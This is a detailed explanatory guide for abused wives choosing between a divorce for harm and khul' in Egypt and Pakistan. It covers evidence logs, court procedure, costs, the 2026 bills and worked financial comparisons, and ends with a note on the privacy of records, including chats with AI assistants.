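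The first two entries are much stronger together. The doctor recorded the bruises within 12 hours, the neighbour can confirm that the husband was in the flat at the relevant time, and the message comes close to an admission. A judge who insists on eyewitnesses could still find this insufficient, since nobody saw the punches. A woman who collected only paperwork might have left out the insult on 19 April, which no document records. Yet it may be the easiest event to prove under Egypt's traditional rule, because two men heard it directly.

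Falduti and Radu (2025), in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, tested a chatbot that collects similar details from victims of image-based sexual abuse, such as people whose former partners have posted intimate pictures of them. It asks short questions one at a time about where and when the incident happened, when the victim discovered it and what she knows. It then drafts a report with blanks for her personal details, so she need not give them to the chatbot. The aim is to record specific details early and spare her the anxiety of an empty page. Three legal and police experts thought the drafts contained enough to start a case. No victims took part, and the tool ran on GPT-4o mini, now an old model, so the study is better evidence for the questions than for the software.

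The description in their sample report correctly separates what the victim saw (a named contact sharing the pictures) from what she suspects (that her former partner posted them first). But under "location of the incident", the tool wrote that the place was unknown and "assumed to involve the ex-partner", which puts a suspicion about a person in a field meant for a place. In a divorce case, the husband's lawyer could use such a mistake to suggest that the wife was guessing elsewhere too.

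She should write each entry as soon as she safely can and note when she wrote it. For older events, "about a week after Eid" is better than an exact date she can't be sure of. If she remembers more later, she can add a dated note without changing the original entry. Keeping the log where her husband won't find it is a separate and serious problem.

The log is still her own account, so it doesn't count as another witness in a court that requires a certain number of them. It helps her lawyer draft a petition that her witnesses won't contradict, and helps her give the same details when she is questioned months later. In Pakistan, a wife's detailed and consistent testimony may be enough to prove cruelty, so that consistency could decide the case.

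Weak entries such as the one for 2 May should stay in. Human Rights Watch explains that if an Egyptian court rejects her claim and she files again without enough proof, the judge must appoint arbitrators. A push that left no mark may not persuade a judge, but the arbitrators can ask her sister about it.

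## The court case from filing to judgment

Suppose that Samar lives in Giza with her husband and their three-year-old daughter. He beats her, and she wants a divorce on the ground of harm. She has a hospital report and one neighbour who saw a beating. Her case will go to a family court, where three judges sit with two social and psychological experts, at least one of whom is a woman. The family court is part of the ordinary court system because Egypt abolished its separate sharia courts in the 1950s. Welchman describes Jordan, Lebanon and Palestine as still using theirs.

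### The settlement office

Under Law No. 10 of 2004, Samar must first apply to a settlement office in the court building, where specialists in law, social work and psychology try to get the couple to agree. They have 15 days, or two weeks longer if both spouses consent. If they fail, she can file her suit.

The attempt to settle usually fails. Al-Sharmani, in *Recent Reforms in Personal Status Laws and Women's Empowerment*, interviewed 53 women with cases in the family courts in 2007, and only two had settled at this stage, both over maintenance. She found many of the women through lawyers and a women's organisation, so her sample probably leaves out wives who settled early. The settlement offices' own figures show somewhat higher rates. Six offices in Alexandria settled 593 of the 4,177 cases they received in the first months of 2007 (about 14 percent), and an office in Giza settled 233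 of 1,382 in the year to September 2006 (about 17 percent).

Neither spouse has to attend the sessions with the specialists, because a lawyer can go instead. Husbands often stayed away, and their lawyers had little reason to settle a case that would earn them more in court. But the rule also helps a woman who is afraid of her husband, since she can send her lawyer. The offices were cramped, and specialists often held several sessions in one room. Some women said that the specialists had pressed them to go back to their husbands, although Al-Sharmani's team saw no bias in the sessions it observed.

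### When he finds out

Samar's husband will probably learn of the case from the settlement office's summons, before she has filed a petition. Many of the men Al-Sharmani interviewed saw a wife's application to the office as a hostile act meant to drag them to court. A man who already beats his wife may well become more dangerous when he receives the summons, though the study did not measure violence at this stage.

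Samar may have some control over when the summons arrives. The offices Al-Sharmani observed had no postage, so the wife or her lawyer had to send it. If that is still the practice, Samar can wait to send it until she and her daughter are somewhere safe. The office will ask for her identity card, the marriage certificate and her daughter's birth certificate, so she will need to take them with her.

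In the UAE, a woman in Samar's position could first ask the public prosecutor for a protection order. The interim orders in Egypt's family procedure law deal with maintenance and seeing the children, and none keeps a violent husband away from his wife. Samar can report an assault to the police, but she should not count on the family court to protect her while it considers her case.

She also has to decide where to file. According to Andersen's *Law No. 1 of 2000* (2026), an English translation of the procedure law, a wife can sue for divorce where either spouse lives. If Samar moves to her parents' town, she can file there instead of travelling back to Giza, but her husband would learn roughly where she is from her choice of court.

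### The petition and what it costs

Samar's petition has to set out how her husband wronged her, the ground for divorce and what she wants the court to order. The petitions in Al-Sharmani's files were short and mostly quoted the statutes. Samar's lawyer should add the main incidents from her log and, if her husband also fails to support her, plead that as a separate ground.

A wife whose marriage was never registered can still ask for a divorce if she has some written proof of the marriage. But if her husband denies it, the court will not hear her other claims under the contract, such as maintenance, without an official document.

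The law exempts maintenance claims from court fees at every stage, but not divorce petitions. Samar should ask the court registry what she will have to pay and whether a lawyer must sign her petition. The law waives the signature in the lower courts, where the judge can appoint a lawyer at public expense. In 2000, those courts heard maintenance and custody cases, while a higher court heard divorces. The family courts now hear both, and it is unclear from the law's text whether the waiver covers divorce. Local bar associations must provide legal aid, and some settlement specialists referred women without lawyers to the Association for the Development and Enhancement of Women, an Egyptian charity.

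### In court

Samar or her lawyer has to make sure her husband receives the court's summons. A husband can delay the case by avoiding the person delivering the summons. One husband in Al-Sharmani's study had not supported his wife for twenty years. He evaded summonses and missed hearings, and her khul' case had already lasted more than a year.

The judges must try to reconcile the couple before granting a divorce. Because Samar has a child, they must try at least twice, 30 to 60 days apart. A spouse who knows about a reconciliation hearing and misses it without an acceptable excuse counts as having refused to reconcile. Samar wants to refuse anyway, so she loses little if her lawyer does it for her.

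The experts then meet the couple and write a report, and a public prosecutor submits an opinion. Neither document is likely to help the wife much. Six of the eight judges Al-Sharmani interviewed said they learned nothing new from the experts' reports, and all eight said that prosecutors mostly deferred to the court. An expert's opinion also does not count as proof of harm. Waiting for these documents can mean further adjournments, though one judge had begun to collect them all during a single adjournment.

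Samar may wait hours for a hearing that lasts a few minutes. In the Giza courtroom where Al-Sharmani did most of her observation, the judges dealt with 150 to 200 cases a day and spent much more time checking documents than listening to people. Lindbekk saw a judge cut off a Cairo lawyer who had begun with "The story is..." because the judge had two sessions that day. A missing power of attorney or proof of delivery can lead to another adjournment, so Samar's lawyer should check the file before each hearing.

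The judges can hear the case in private, but they must announce the judgment in public.

### Money and housing during the case

While the case continues, the court can order Samar's husband to pay temporary maintenance. According to Al-Sharmani, a 1985 law entitles a wife in financial need to such an order within two weeks of the start of litigation, but only three of the women she interviewed had one, although 38 had claimed maintenance. Some judges refused because they thought lawyers dragged out a case once the money was coming in. Others granted it if the lawyer proved the wife needed it, so Samar's lawyer should ask for it at once and attach proof of her rent, her debts and the cost of her daughter's care.

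Samar's husband may hide what he earns. The police usually asked a local official, the *sheikh al-hara*, to make informal inquiries in the husband's neighbourhood, and women said that husbands bribed him. Private employers sometimes supplied false salary records. Several judges and activists told Al-Sharmani that public prosecutors should investigate husbands' incomes instead. Article 23 of the 2000 law already requires this when the spouses seriously dispute the husband's income and the documents don't settle it. The prosecutor has 30 days to report, and employers and public bodies must hand over what they know, subject to bank secrecy. Her lawyer can ask the court to apply the article.

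A maintenance judgment takes effect immediately, even if the husband objects. The state-owned Nasser Social Bank can pay the wife and recover the money from him. Up to 25 percent of his salary can go towards maintenance for a wife, with higher limits when he also owes money to his children or parents. If a court finds that he can pay a final award and he still refuses, it can imprison him for up to 30 days. In 16 of the study's 19 completed maintenance cases, the woman was receiving the money. Agreements made at the settlement office were harder to enforce because the bank stopped paying on them in 2006.

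Housing is a bigger gap, because the interim orders in the 2000 law don't include the right to stay in the marital home or money for another home. Most women without savings have to rely on relatives, who may then try to control the case. One woman moved in with her parents and five siblings after filing for khul'. Her family wanted the final say in her decisions, and when she once visited her lawyer alone, her brother kept phoning to ask where she was.

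### What he may do in reply

Samar's husband will probably deny the beatings and may produce witnesses. He may also file an obedience claim, asking the court to find that he has a suitable home for her and that she should be living in it. Seven of the 11 men Al-Sharmani interviewed had filed one, mostly in response to maintenance claims. If he wins this claim, the court can end Samar's maintenance.

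She has 30 days to object, and she can argue that the home is unsuitable or unsafe, so her hospital report is useful even before the judges decide on the divorce. She should also check who owns the flat, because one judge said that husbands passed off the homes of parents or friends as their own. A husband can win on this point by proving that a home exists, even when he has neglected his family. One man did so although, according to his wife, he had not supported her or the children for eleven years.

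A husband can also use the children to pressure his wife into giving up her financial rights. A woman in her late twenties was suing for divorce after her husband and his parents had beaten her. The court's experts got him to promise a separate flat and financial support, so she agreed to drop the case and spent the night with him. When she woke up, he had gone and taken their baby daughter. Over the next month he tried to make her return her wedding jewellery and give up her deferred mahr and her mut'a. Samar should not withdraw her suit in return for a promise until her husband has kept it.

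If he takes their daughter, Samar can go to the public prosecutor without waiting for a custody judgment. Under Article 70, a senior prosecutor can order him to hand over a child young enough to be in a woman's custody, and the order takes effect immediately. Many women and some police officers don't know this. When one mother reported that her husband had taken their two-year-old, the police weren't sure they could act because the couple were still married.

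He may go to the police and accuse her of defamation or of inventing an assault. Al-Sharmani reports that some litigants and their lawyers invented assaults, or provoked fights, because they needed a police report for a harm case. A judge who has seen this may distrust a complaint that Samar makes a week before she files. She can reduce the risk of a defamation complaint by keeping her accusations to the police, her doctor, her lawyer and the court.

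### If she wins, and if she doesn't

If the judges accept that the husband harmed his wife, they grant the divorce, but he can appeal. Either spouse can take the case only as far as the Court of Appeal, because the 2004 law ended further appeals to the Court of Cassation. Andersen still includes the old articles on cassation, which no longer describe the procedure, including one that suspends a divorce until the time for that appeal has passed. Neither spouse can appeal a khul' judgment.

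Once the judgment is final, Samar should get a certified copy and make sure the civil registry records the divorce. If her husband pronounces a talaq during the case and later denies it, she does not need a notary's certificate to prove it, because the Supreme Constitutional Court struck down that requirement in 2006. If he claims to have taken her back during the waiting period and she denies it, he generally has to show that he sent her official notice within 60 days of registering the divorce, or 90 if she does not menstruate.

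With only one eyewitness, Samar could easily lose, and she would still be married. On appeal she can't replace her claim with a different one, but she can add to the grounds for it. If her petition mentioned only beatings, her lawyer could try to add her husband's failure to support her. The general law of civil procedure sets the deadline for most appeals, so she should ask on the day of the judgment exactly when her deadline falls.

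She can also file for divorce on the ground of harm again. If she fails to prove harm a second time, the judge must appoint arbitrators, which can lead to a divorce for discord. She could instead file for khul' and accept what she must give up to get it.

### How long it takes

Al-Sharmani recorded these durations in 2007:

| Type of case | Finished cases | Cases still open |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce for harm | 1, after a year and a half | 7, open for 1 to 3 years |
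| Khul' | 4: one after six weeks, three after 1 to 2 years | 13, open for 1 to 2 years |
| Maintenance | 19, after 1 to 4 years | 19, open for 1 to 2 years |

One finished harm case is too few to show how much faster khul' is, and the open cases had not yet reached their full length. The ranges are also approximate, since Al-Sharmani describes one open khul' case as only nine months old. The law limits the arbitrators' attempt at reconciliation to three months, but most of the khul' cases took far longer than that limit suggests. Disputes over how much mahr the husband had paid caused some of the delay. He could claim to have paid more than the contract stated, and some judges then heard witnesses on the amount.

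More recent evidence is limited. A Cairo judge told Lindbekk that he could write a khul' verdict from a template in three minutes, but other judges told her that family cases could take months or years. Egypt Today's *Deep dive into Egypt’s controversial amendments to Personal Status Law* (2026) reports that 1.7 million cases were pending in the family courts in May, a backlog the government hopes its family bill will reduce. Samar should plan to support herself for at least a year, and longer if her husband appeals. A Moroccan wife who files for discord at least has the six-month limit.

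### When one of them lives abroad

If Samar's husband moves abroad and no longer has a home in Egypt, she can still sue in the court where she lives. If she leaves instead, she can file where he lives. The law does not specify a court for a couple who have both left and have no domicile in Egypt. A spouse without a domicile there has 60 days to appeal.

Al-Sharmani reports that the constitutional court has ruled against a husband's right to restrict his wife's travel. But the head of the family court can decide disputes about travel abroad after hearing both sides, so a wife who plans to leave with her children should ask a lawyer whether their father could stop them at the border.

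These rules determine where she can sue, but the 2000 law does not specify which country's divorce rules apply to a marriage made abroad, or whether Egypt will recognise a foreign divorce. A woman with ties to two countries needs advice from a lawyer in each before she files. Otherwise she could be divorced in one country but still married in the other, where her husband might claim her obedience or she might be unable to remarry. In the UAE, where religion also affects which law applies, a wife should find out which law covers her marriage before she collects evidence of harm, because that law may not require any.

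## Khul' or a fault-based claim: what each costs

Samar, who has a hospital report and one eyewitness, could file for khul' instead of claiming harm. She would not have to prove that her husband beat her, and he could not appeal the judgment. In return, she would pay back her prompt mahr and give up the money he would have owed her after a talaq. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the sums in her marriage contract, her chance of proving harm, and how much of any award she could collect. Jurists still disagree about whether a court can grant khul' against the husband's will, and that disagreement can affect a woman long after her divorce.

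### Does the husband have to agree?

Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled in *Khurshid Bibi v. Muhammad Amin* in 1967 that a wife could obtain khul' without her husband's consent. She had to satisfy the judge that refusing her would force her to stay in a marriage she hated, but she did not have to prove that her husband had done anything wrong. The ruling came more than thirty years before Egypt's khul' law, though Sonneveld notes that it attracted little attention abroad.

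Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Hanafi scholar who sat for years on the Supreme Court's Shariat Appellate Bench, argued in an Urdu rebuttal that khul' is a contract, so both spouses must agree to it. The Prophet had told Thabit ibn Qays to take back his garden and divorce his wife, and Usmani read this as advice. If a judge could end the marriage himself, he reasoned, the Prophet would not have needed to tell Thabit to pronounce the divorce. Usmani accepted that a judge can dissolve a marriage against the husband's will, but only on a recognised ground, such as the husband's failure to maintain his wife.

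The Prophet's wording gives only limited support to the argument that khul' requires the husband's consent. Maliki judges also tell a husband to pronounce the divorce before they do it themselves, so the Prophet could have instructed Thabit and still had the power to overrule him. Maliki arbitrators could separate a couple and cancel some or all of the deferred mahr without the husband's agreement, which is close to a khul' without his consent. Usmani's claim that most classical jurists required consent is stronger.

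Even after a court grants a wife khul', her family or a future husband's family may consider her still married if they share Usmani's view. A divorce for proven harm is less open to that objection, because Usmani and the courts agree that a judge can end a marriage on a recognised ground.

Shahab Saqib, a Pakistani lawyer writing for the Oxford Human Rights Hub, criticises *Khurshid Bibi* for a different reason. He argues that the judges let women avoid the rules of evidence but did not change those rules, so most women still could not prove a fault-based claim. If he is right, a woman with a good claim but no witnesses has been paying for her divorce because the courts would not change what counts as proof.

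### What an Egyptian wife returns, forgoes and keeps

Article 20 of Egypt's Law No. 1 of 2000 lets the spouses agree on khul' or the wife sue for it alone. If she sues, she returns the mahr and gives up her deferred mahr, her 'idda maintenance and any mut'a. She does not lose custody or child support, because the law does not let her give up her children's rights in exchange for the divorce. Since 2005, children have stayed with their mother until age 15, according to *Implementing the law of khul’ in Egypt* (Lindbekk, 2020).

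A private agreement can still cost the children money. In 1987 more than a third of the divorce requests in Rabat and Salé were for khul' by agreement. Sonneveld reports that the wife usually gave up her children's maintenance in these agreements, which Morocco's 1993 code prohibited. If a husband offers to cooperate as long as his wife "asks for nothing", it is worth checking whether he means only her own claims or the children's maintenance too.

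Egyptian courts took some years to settle what a wife has to return. Article 20 uses the word *sadaq* (dower) without defining it. Most judges took it to mean the prompt mahr in the marriage contract, but many included the deferred mahr or the engagement presents. Some women therefore had to pay their husbands a deferred mahr they had never received, or the value of presents the family had sold when money was short. After decisions by higher courts, judges agreed that *sadaq* means the prompt mahr. All ten khul' rulings that Sonneveld picked at random from a Cairo courthouse in February 2016 used the amount in the contract.

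That amount is often one Egyptian pound. The registrar frequently charges about 5 percent of the prompt mahr, so couples write down a token sum and exchange the real one privately. A wife whose contract records a token sum has almost nothing to repay unless her husband objects and tries to prove what he really paid. According to Sonneveld, husbands at first asked the judge in the khul' case to investigate, but under the 2016 rulings a husband who disputed the sum had to file a separate case. Samar should check her contract before assuming that khul' is expensive, and should keep any record of what her husband paid.

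Between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, some Moroccan wives obtained a khul' with their husbands' consent, then tried to reclaim the mahr they had surrendered by proving past harm. They sometimes succeeded. An Egyptian wife cannot count on doing the same, because she waives her claims in front of the judge and neither spouse can appeal the judgment.

### Khul' in the Cairo courts

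Khul' became popular almost immediately. In 2001, a year after the reform, 2,695 women in Cairo asked for khul' and 2,509 for a fault-based divorce. In Sohag, in the more conservative south, fault-based claims still outnumbered khul' claims by 352 to 186. Khul' then became more common relative to fault-based divorce. Lindbekk reports from official statistics that judicial divorces initiated by wives rose from 1,494 in 2008 to 9,364 in 2017, and that about 77 percent of them were by khul'.

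These figures do not show that women thought the price was fair. Most of the women who used khul' were from poorer backgrounds, and they commonly complained of abuse, drug addiction, or a husband who was in prison or did not support them, all of which could have supported a fault-based claim. They told Sonneveld they did not believe they would ever collect the money, even if they won such a claim. A wife loses very little by giving up her financial claims against a husband who has nothing or hides what he has.

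A khul' hearing can be very short. Lindbekk studied 2,000 cases from five Cairo family courts and attended sessions between 2013 and 2015. In one session she considers typical, the judge asked a woman in her early thirties whether she gave up all her financial rights and whether she had children. He then asked if there was "another chance", and she shook her head. The law also requires the wife to declare that she resents married life and fears she cannot keep within the limits God has set, but the judge did not ask her to declare this.

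Other judges were stricter. One had told Lindbekk that a brief statement of aversion was enough, then sternly told a woman in court that it was not, so a lawyer should prepare the wife to make the full declaration. Some judges routinely cited the Hanafi doctrine that khul' is a transaction like a sale, which gives the impression that the husband has to agree. Article 20 does not require his consent, and a wife who hears the doctrine cited in court should not take it as a refusal. Lindbekk counts 37 constitutional court challenges to the article, the last decided in 2017, and it remains in force.

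Women who had reason to complain of violence still faced moral pressure. In February 2014, Lindbekk watched the court's experts interview a teacher who wanted khul' and her husband, a lawyer. Before the wife came in, another man waiting his turn suggested that the husband slap her five times. The wife said that her husband had insulted and beaten her, which he denied. She said that she had come to finish the procedure and had given up her rights. The expert then said that "hell is mainly populated by women in pursuit of khul'" and mentioned divorce for harm as an alternative. Before leaving, the wife said only that she wanted nothing from her husband and that it was over. Afterwards the expert admitted that she could not tell which of them was right.

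The expert's suggestion would have required the wife to prove the beatings at trial. It is unclear whether she had any evidence, or whether anyone asked. The husband already knew that he could not stop her, and said he had come mainly to put his opinion on record for their child.

### The khul' terms of the 2026 family bill

Egypt's Cabinet approved its family bill on 29 April 2026 and sent it to parliament. On 24 October a conference called for quick action on family legislation, and the news site Sada El-Balad then reported that the bill's provisions were still proposals. By the start of November, parliament also had a bill from the Justice Party before it. Unless parliament has since passed either bill, Article 20 of the 2000 law still governs khul'.

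Article 83 of the Cabinet's bill keeps the basic exchange in khul'. According to Sada El-Balad, the wife would return the prompt mahr she had received, give up her financial rights and declare her aversion in court. She would keep custody and her wage for caring for the children, and they would keep their maintenance and other rights. Neither spouse could appeal the ruling.

The bill would also take away a wife's maintenance for a period before she asked for khul'. Sonneveld does not list past maintenance among the rights a wife gives up under the 2000 law, so this could be a new cost for a woman whose husband stopped supporting her long before she filed. If he owed her ten months at 300 a month, she could lose another 3,000. She might do better to claim the arrears first, though the published summary does not cover how the bill would treat a maintenance judgment she already had.

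The time allowed for reconciliation would fall from three months to two. The court would appoint an arbitrator from each family, or others if it preferred, and hear both spouses under oath. But to file for khul' in the first three years of marriage, a wife would need permission from the head of the family court, who would first try to reconcile the couple. If she skipped this step, the court would reject her suit on procedural grounds. Sada El-Balad mentions no exemption for violence. A husband who wanted a talaq in those years would also have to apply to the court first.

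The restrictions that Sada El-Balad describes apply to talaq and khul' early in a marriage. Samar's daughter is three, so Samar has probably been married too long for them to affect her. A woman whose husband starts beating her in the first year would face an extra step before khul', the easier of the two divorces. Some newly married women might therefore file fault-based claims instead.

The bill could also make those claims more valuable, because couples could set the wife's 'idda maintenance and mut'a in an annex to the marriage contract, which she could enforce directly. That would help a wife who wins a fault-based divorce collect the money, but a wife who chose khul' would presumably still have to give it up.

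The Justice Party's bill would, in certain cases, require a man to house his ex-wife after 20 years of marriage. One of the party's MPs told Sada El-Balad that the provision was meant for a wife who had not caused the divorce. A woman who files for khul' might not qualify, even if she filed because her husband had beaten her.

### Samar's sum

Suppose Samar has received a prompt mahr of 5,000 pounds, and the contract records the full amount. Her husband still owes her a deferred mahr of 15,000. The court would set her maintenance at 300 a month and her mut'a at 24 months' maintenance, the legal minimum. These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but nobody could live on 300 pounds a month in Cairo today.

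| | After khul' | After proving harm |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mahr, already paid | Returns 5,000 | Keeps 5,000 |
| Deferred mahr | Nothing | 15,000 |
| 'Idda maintenance, 3 × 300 | Nothing | 900 |
| Mut'a, 24 × 300 | Nothing | 7,200 |
| Total | 0 | 28,100 |

If she proves harm, she keeps 5,000 and the court awards her 23,100, so she is 28,100 better off than after khul'. Custody and child support are the same in both cases, so they don't affect the difference.

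Trying to prove harm also costs money. Suppose the lawyer, travel and lost wages come to 6,000 more than she would spend on khul' alone, and she can still file for khul' if she loses. She pays the 6,000 whatever happens and gains 28,100 only if she wins. On average, she comes out ahead financially if her chance of winning is more than 6,000 ÷ 28,100, or about 21 percent.

A judgment is worth less if her husband does not pay. If she can collect only half of the 23,100, winning leaves her 16,550 better off (5,000 plus 11,550), and her chance of success has to exceed 36 percent for the claim to be worth its cost. If she can collect nothing, even a certain win is not worth it, because she would spend 6,000 to keep 5,000.

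The contract matters nearly as much. If it records a prompt mahr of one pound and her husband does not contest it, she can keep the 5,000 after khul' too, which removes that part of the advantage of proving harm. The thresholds then rise:

| Prompt mahr in the contract | She collects the whole award | She collects half |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 36% |
| 1 | 26% | 52% |

A husband sometimes answers a khul' suit with a talaq because he would rather divorce his wife than have her divorce him. Egyptians call a man whose wife has obtained khul' *makhlu'*, a word that suggests a pulled tooth. A well-off father told Sonneveld that his wife had filed for khul' although she could not afford to repay her high prompt mahr. He said she knew he would repudiate her instead and pay. We have only his account, but a khul' petition can evidently bring a wife more than she is legally entitled to. If one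 husband in five reacted this way and paid in full, khul' would be worth more, and Samar's first threshold would rise from 21 to 27 percent.

None of this establishes Samar's own chance of proving harm. The Tunisian court at Ben Arous accepted 44 percent of the harm claims it decided, which is above three of the four thresholds in the table, but the judge there preferred to rely on other courts' judgments, and Samar has none. Her single eyewitness also does not satisfy the traditional Egyptian rule. If her lawyer puts her chance at 15 percent, she would lose about 1,800 on average by trying to prove harm first. If a second neighbour agrees to testify and her chance rises to 40 percent, she would gain about 5,200 on average. Finding out whether that neighbour will testify would help her more than a more precise estimate of the mut'a.

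### What the arithmetic leaves out

An average can be misleading for someone who will go through this only once. With a 30 percent chance of success, Samar gains about 2,400 on average by trying to prove harm, but seven in ten women in her position would end up 6,000 poorer. If she would have to borrow the 6,000 from the brother who wants her to go home, she may reasonably decide not to try, even though the average gain is positive.

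Delay makes a deferred mahr less valuable because it is a fixed sum written into the marriage contract. If prices rose by 20 percent a year, 15,000 pounds paid two years late would buy what about 10,400 buys now. Many Egyptian fault-based cases took two years or more, according to Sonneveld, but the khul' cases in Al-Sharmani's study were often slow as well, so the difference in time is less certain than the difference in money. Samar would also remain married until a fault-based case ended, so she could not remarry, and her husband could go on using obedience claims against her.

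Her safety could matter more than all of these sums. A longer case gives a violent man more time and more reasons to pressure her, and a claim for harm requires her to accuse him in front of witnesses. Khul' also carries risks. He still receives a summons, the court still tries to reconcile them, and the law requires her to declare in person that she cannot live with him, so he will know where she is going to be on a particular day. A man who feels humiliated by khul' may also be more dangerous than one who expects to win a trial about harm. The Egyptian studies of khul' describe the humiliation but do not measure whether violence follows.

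The stigma affects women too. Lindbekk heard judges and experts repeat a saying attributed to the Prophet that a woman who seeks divorce without good reason will never smell the scent of paradise. If a woman proves that her husband beat her, the judgment records her reason, whereas a khul' judgment records only her aversion to him, and she may have to explain the rest to her relatives herself. Some women would value a judgment of harm highly, while others would rather pay for khul' than describe the beatings to a room of strangers.

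### Pakistan: when the court chooses khula for her

Courts have made this choice for many Pakistani wives. A 2002 amendment to section 10 of the Family Courts Act required judges to dissolve a marriage as soon as reconciliation failed, and to restore to the husband the dower his wife had received. It applied to suits for dissolution in general, whether the wife wanted khula or was suing for cruelty. A busy judge could therefore dispose of a cruelty claim without a trial, and the wife would have to return her dower.

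In 2015 Punjab's legislature capped what a judge granting khula could make the wife surrender at a quarter of her prompt dower or half of her deferred dower. In 2022 the Federal Shariat Court, which decides whether statutes conflict with Islamic injunctions, struck down these limits. (In 2014 the same court had refused to strike down judges' power to grant khula without the husband's consent, so it did not accept Usmani's view.) The provinces have their own versions of section 10, so what khula would cost a wife depends on which version her court applies.

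Newspaper headlines are a poor guide to whether a woman keeps her dower. In July 2026 the Lahore High Court upheld an order that a husband pay his former wife's dower in a case about cruelty. Dunya News' *LHC rules women abused by husbands retain dower after divorce* (2026) describes the ruling as protecting abused wives from automatically losing their unpaid dower. Mallick's (2026) headline, *Haq Mehr not lost by seeking khula, Lahore High Court rules*, is much broader. A woman who relied on it might ask for khula expecting to keep everything, and then have to return her dower. A month before the July ruling, another Lahore judge ruled on the return of dower in khula and held that a woman can be entitled to it even if the couple never lived together, according to Dunya News' *Woman entitled to dower even if she never lived with husband* (2026). Forfeiture may therefore not be automatic in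 every khula case, but a wife can't count on keeping her dower.

#### Seema Hanif Khan

The Supreme Court considered what a wife can lose through a forced khula in the case of Seema Hanif Khan, a doctor who married in 2015. Her marriage contract promised her a plot of land in Islamabad, 30 tolas of gold, 500,000 rupees in cash and maintenance of 10,000 rupees a month. According to *SC: A Court Cannot Force Khula on a Wife*, by the Karachi advocate Muhammad Iqbal Khan (2026), she sued in July 2017 for cruelty, failure to maintain her and her husband's unauthorised second marriage. Two years later the family court granted her khula, which she had not requested, and ordered her to return the land and the gold. She lost twice more in court before she reached the Supreme Court.

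The judges there dissolved the marriage on the grounds she had pleaded. According to Hamza in *Pakistan’s top court faults lower judiciary for ‘stigmatizing’ woman in divorce case*, they held that a court breaks the law if it converts a suit for dissolution into khula without the wife's consent. She kept her dower, and the court awarded her 10,000 rupees a month in maintenance for the duration of the marriage. Her husband's second marriage was the easiest ground to establish, because a criminal court had already convicted him of contracting it unlawfully and the conviction was final.

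The amount of maintenance depends on when the marriage ended, and neither Hamza nor the advocate gives that date. She would receive roughly 480,000 rupees if it ended with the khula decree of 2019, or about 1.2 million if it lasted until the Supreme Court dissolved it in 2025. In either case, the land and the gold were probably worth far more, and she would have lost both if she had accepted the first judgment.

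#### The Lahore ruling of November 2026

A year later, higher courts were still correcting lower courts on the same point. Maryam Zafar married her cousin in December 2016. She told the court that she was repeatedly taunted because the couple had no children, although medical tests had found that the problem was her husband's. According to *LHC: Cruelty Ends Marriage — Wife Keeps Full Dower* (Khan, 2026), her husband threw her out in April 2020 when she asked for maintenance and for the property promised in her marriage contract. He then asked a court to declare that they had never married.

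The family court in Muzaffargarh rejected his claim and ordered him to pay 500,000 rupees in damages, but it dissolved the marriage by khula, so she lost her dower. It also awarded her 5,000 rupees a month during the 'idda and 150,000 for her dowry articles. The appeal court raised the sum for the dowry articles but cut the damages to 200,000. Her dower reportedly consisted of 5,000 rupees in cash, gold ornaments, land and houses. The reports do not give the property's value, but the awards seem unlikely to have made up for its loss.

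On 26 November 2026 the Lahore High Court replaced the khula with a dissolution for cruelty and declared her entitled to the full dower. The judge found that the lower courts had not properly examined her statement, the witnesses' accounts or the medical reports, according to Dunya News' *Mental, emotional abuse constitutes cruelty and wife entitled to full dower* (2026). He also ordered her husband to pay her 500,000 rupees. The husband's own lawsuit damaged his case. The Urdu newspaper Roznama Dunya (2026) reports that the judge treated his denial of the marriage as proof that he was lying and as support for her account. The advocate adds that the denial counted as cruelty in itself.

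The accounts differ on her dowry articles. The advocate writes that Dunya News reported a further 400,000 rupees for them, but the Dunya News English report contains no such order, and Roznama Dunya reports that the High Court left the lower court's decision on the dowry unchanged. The advocate's article was a draft that he had not been able to check against the court's website. All three accounts give the same main result, that she keeps her dower because the marriage ended for cruelty.

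#### What a wife should say in court

Both women won, but Seema Hanif Khan waited about eight years for her judgment and Maryam Zafar more than six. A wife who can't afford to appeal needs to prevent the conversion in the first court. Under the Supreme Court's ruling of May 2026, a judge who finds cruelty unproven has to let her choose between khula and staying married. Since October he can also consider ending the marriage for discord, which lets her keep her dower. If the trial judge knows about this option, pleading cruelty is less risky for a Pakistani wife than pleading harm is for Samar.

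What a woman tells the court may decide whether she gets khula or a fault-based divorce. In Naila Javed's case, Justice Musarrat Hilali observed that family courts grant khula when a wife expresses aversion to her husband, and that the wife then loses her dower. Dawn's *Courts should not convert divorce cases into ‘khula’* (2026) reports the judge's view that if the aversion has causes, the court should dissolve the marriage on those causes, and that it needs a clear statement from the wife before it can grant khula. A woman who says only that she can't live with her husband any longer gives the court the usual basis for khula. If she wants to keep her dower, she should say what he did to her and ask the court to record that she is not requesting khula.

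## Records that can be used against her

A wife choosing between khul' and a claim of harm often has questions long before she has a lawyer. She may search for what counts as proof, ask an AI assistant whether one witness is enough, and draft what she will tell the judge. These all leave records that other people may read. Her husband may pick up her phone, or his lawyer may ask a court to make her hand over her conversation with the assistant. The company that runs the assistant also has a copy, which a government may request. A precaution against one of these readers may not stop the others.

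### Evidence and plans

Samar's evidence record consists of her hospital report, her husband's messages and her incident log. She keeps these to show a judge, and they lose their value if anyone alters them. Her planning record is anything that shows what she intends to do, such as a search for shelters or a draft of the settlement she would accept. She doesn't need it to prove her case, and she may be safer if much of it is never written down.

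| Item | Record | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital report or police complaint | Evidence | Keep a copy outside the home and memorise the date and file number, so that she can ask for another |
| His threats by text | Evidence | Leave them on the phone that received them and give her lawyer copies |
| Incident log | Evidence | Write it in her own words, leave out her plans, and keep a copy outside the home |
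| When she will leave, and where she will go | Planning | Tell a lawyer or advocate in person if possible |
| The least she would settle for | Planning | Discuss it only with her lawyer |

The safety of a copy kept outside the home depends on who keeps it. Samar may be able to leave it with a sister who believes her, but she can't safely leave it with a brother who wants her to go home. An online account works if her husband doesn't know about it and she has never opened it on a device he uses. A photo library that syncs to the family tablet is one of the worst places to keep pictures of bruises, because her husband could see them there.

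Conversations with an assistant tend to mix evidence and plans. Suppose Samar describes the punches of 3 March, asks whether they are bad enough for a divorce, and adds that she will leave on Thursday while her husband is in Alexandria. The description could have gone in her log. But if her husband reads the chat, he will also learn when she plans to leave and could stay at home to stop her. Her question could hurt her too, because his lawyer could argue that she was looking for a pretext. If she writes "pushed" in the chat and "punched" in her petition, the lawyer can also accuse her of changing her story.
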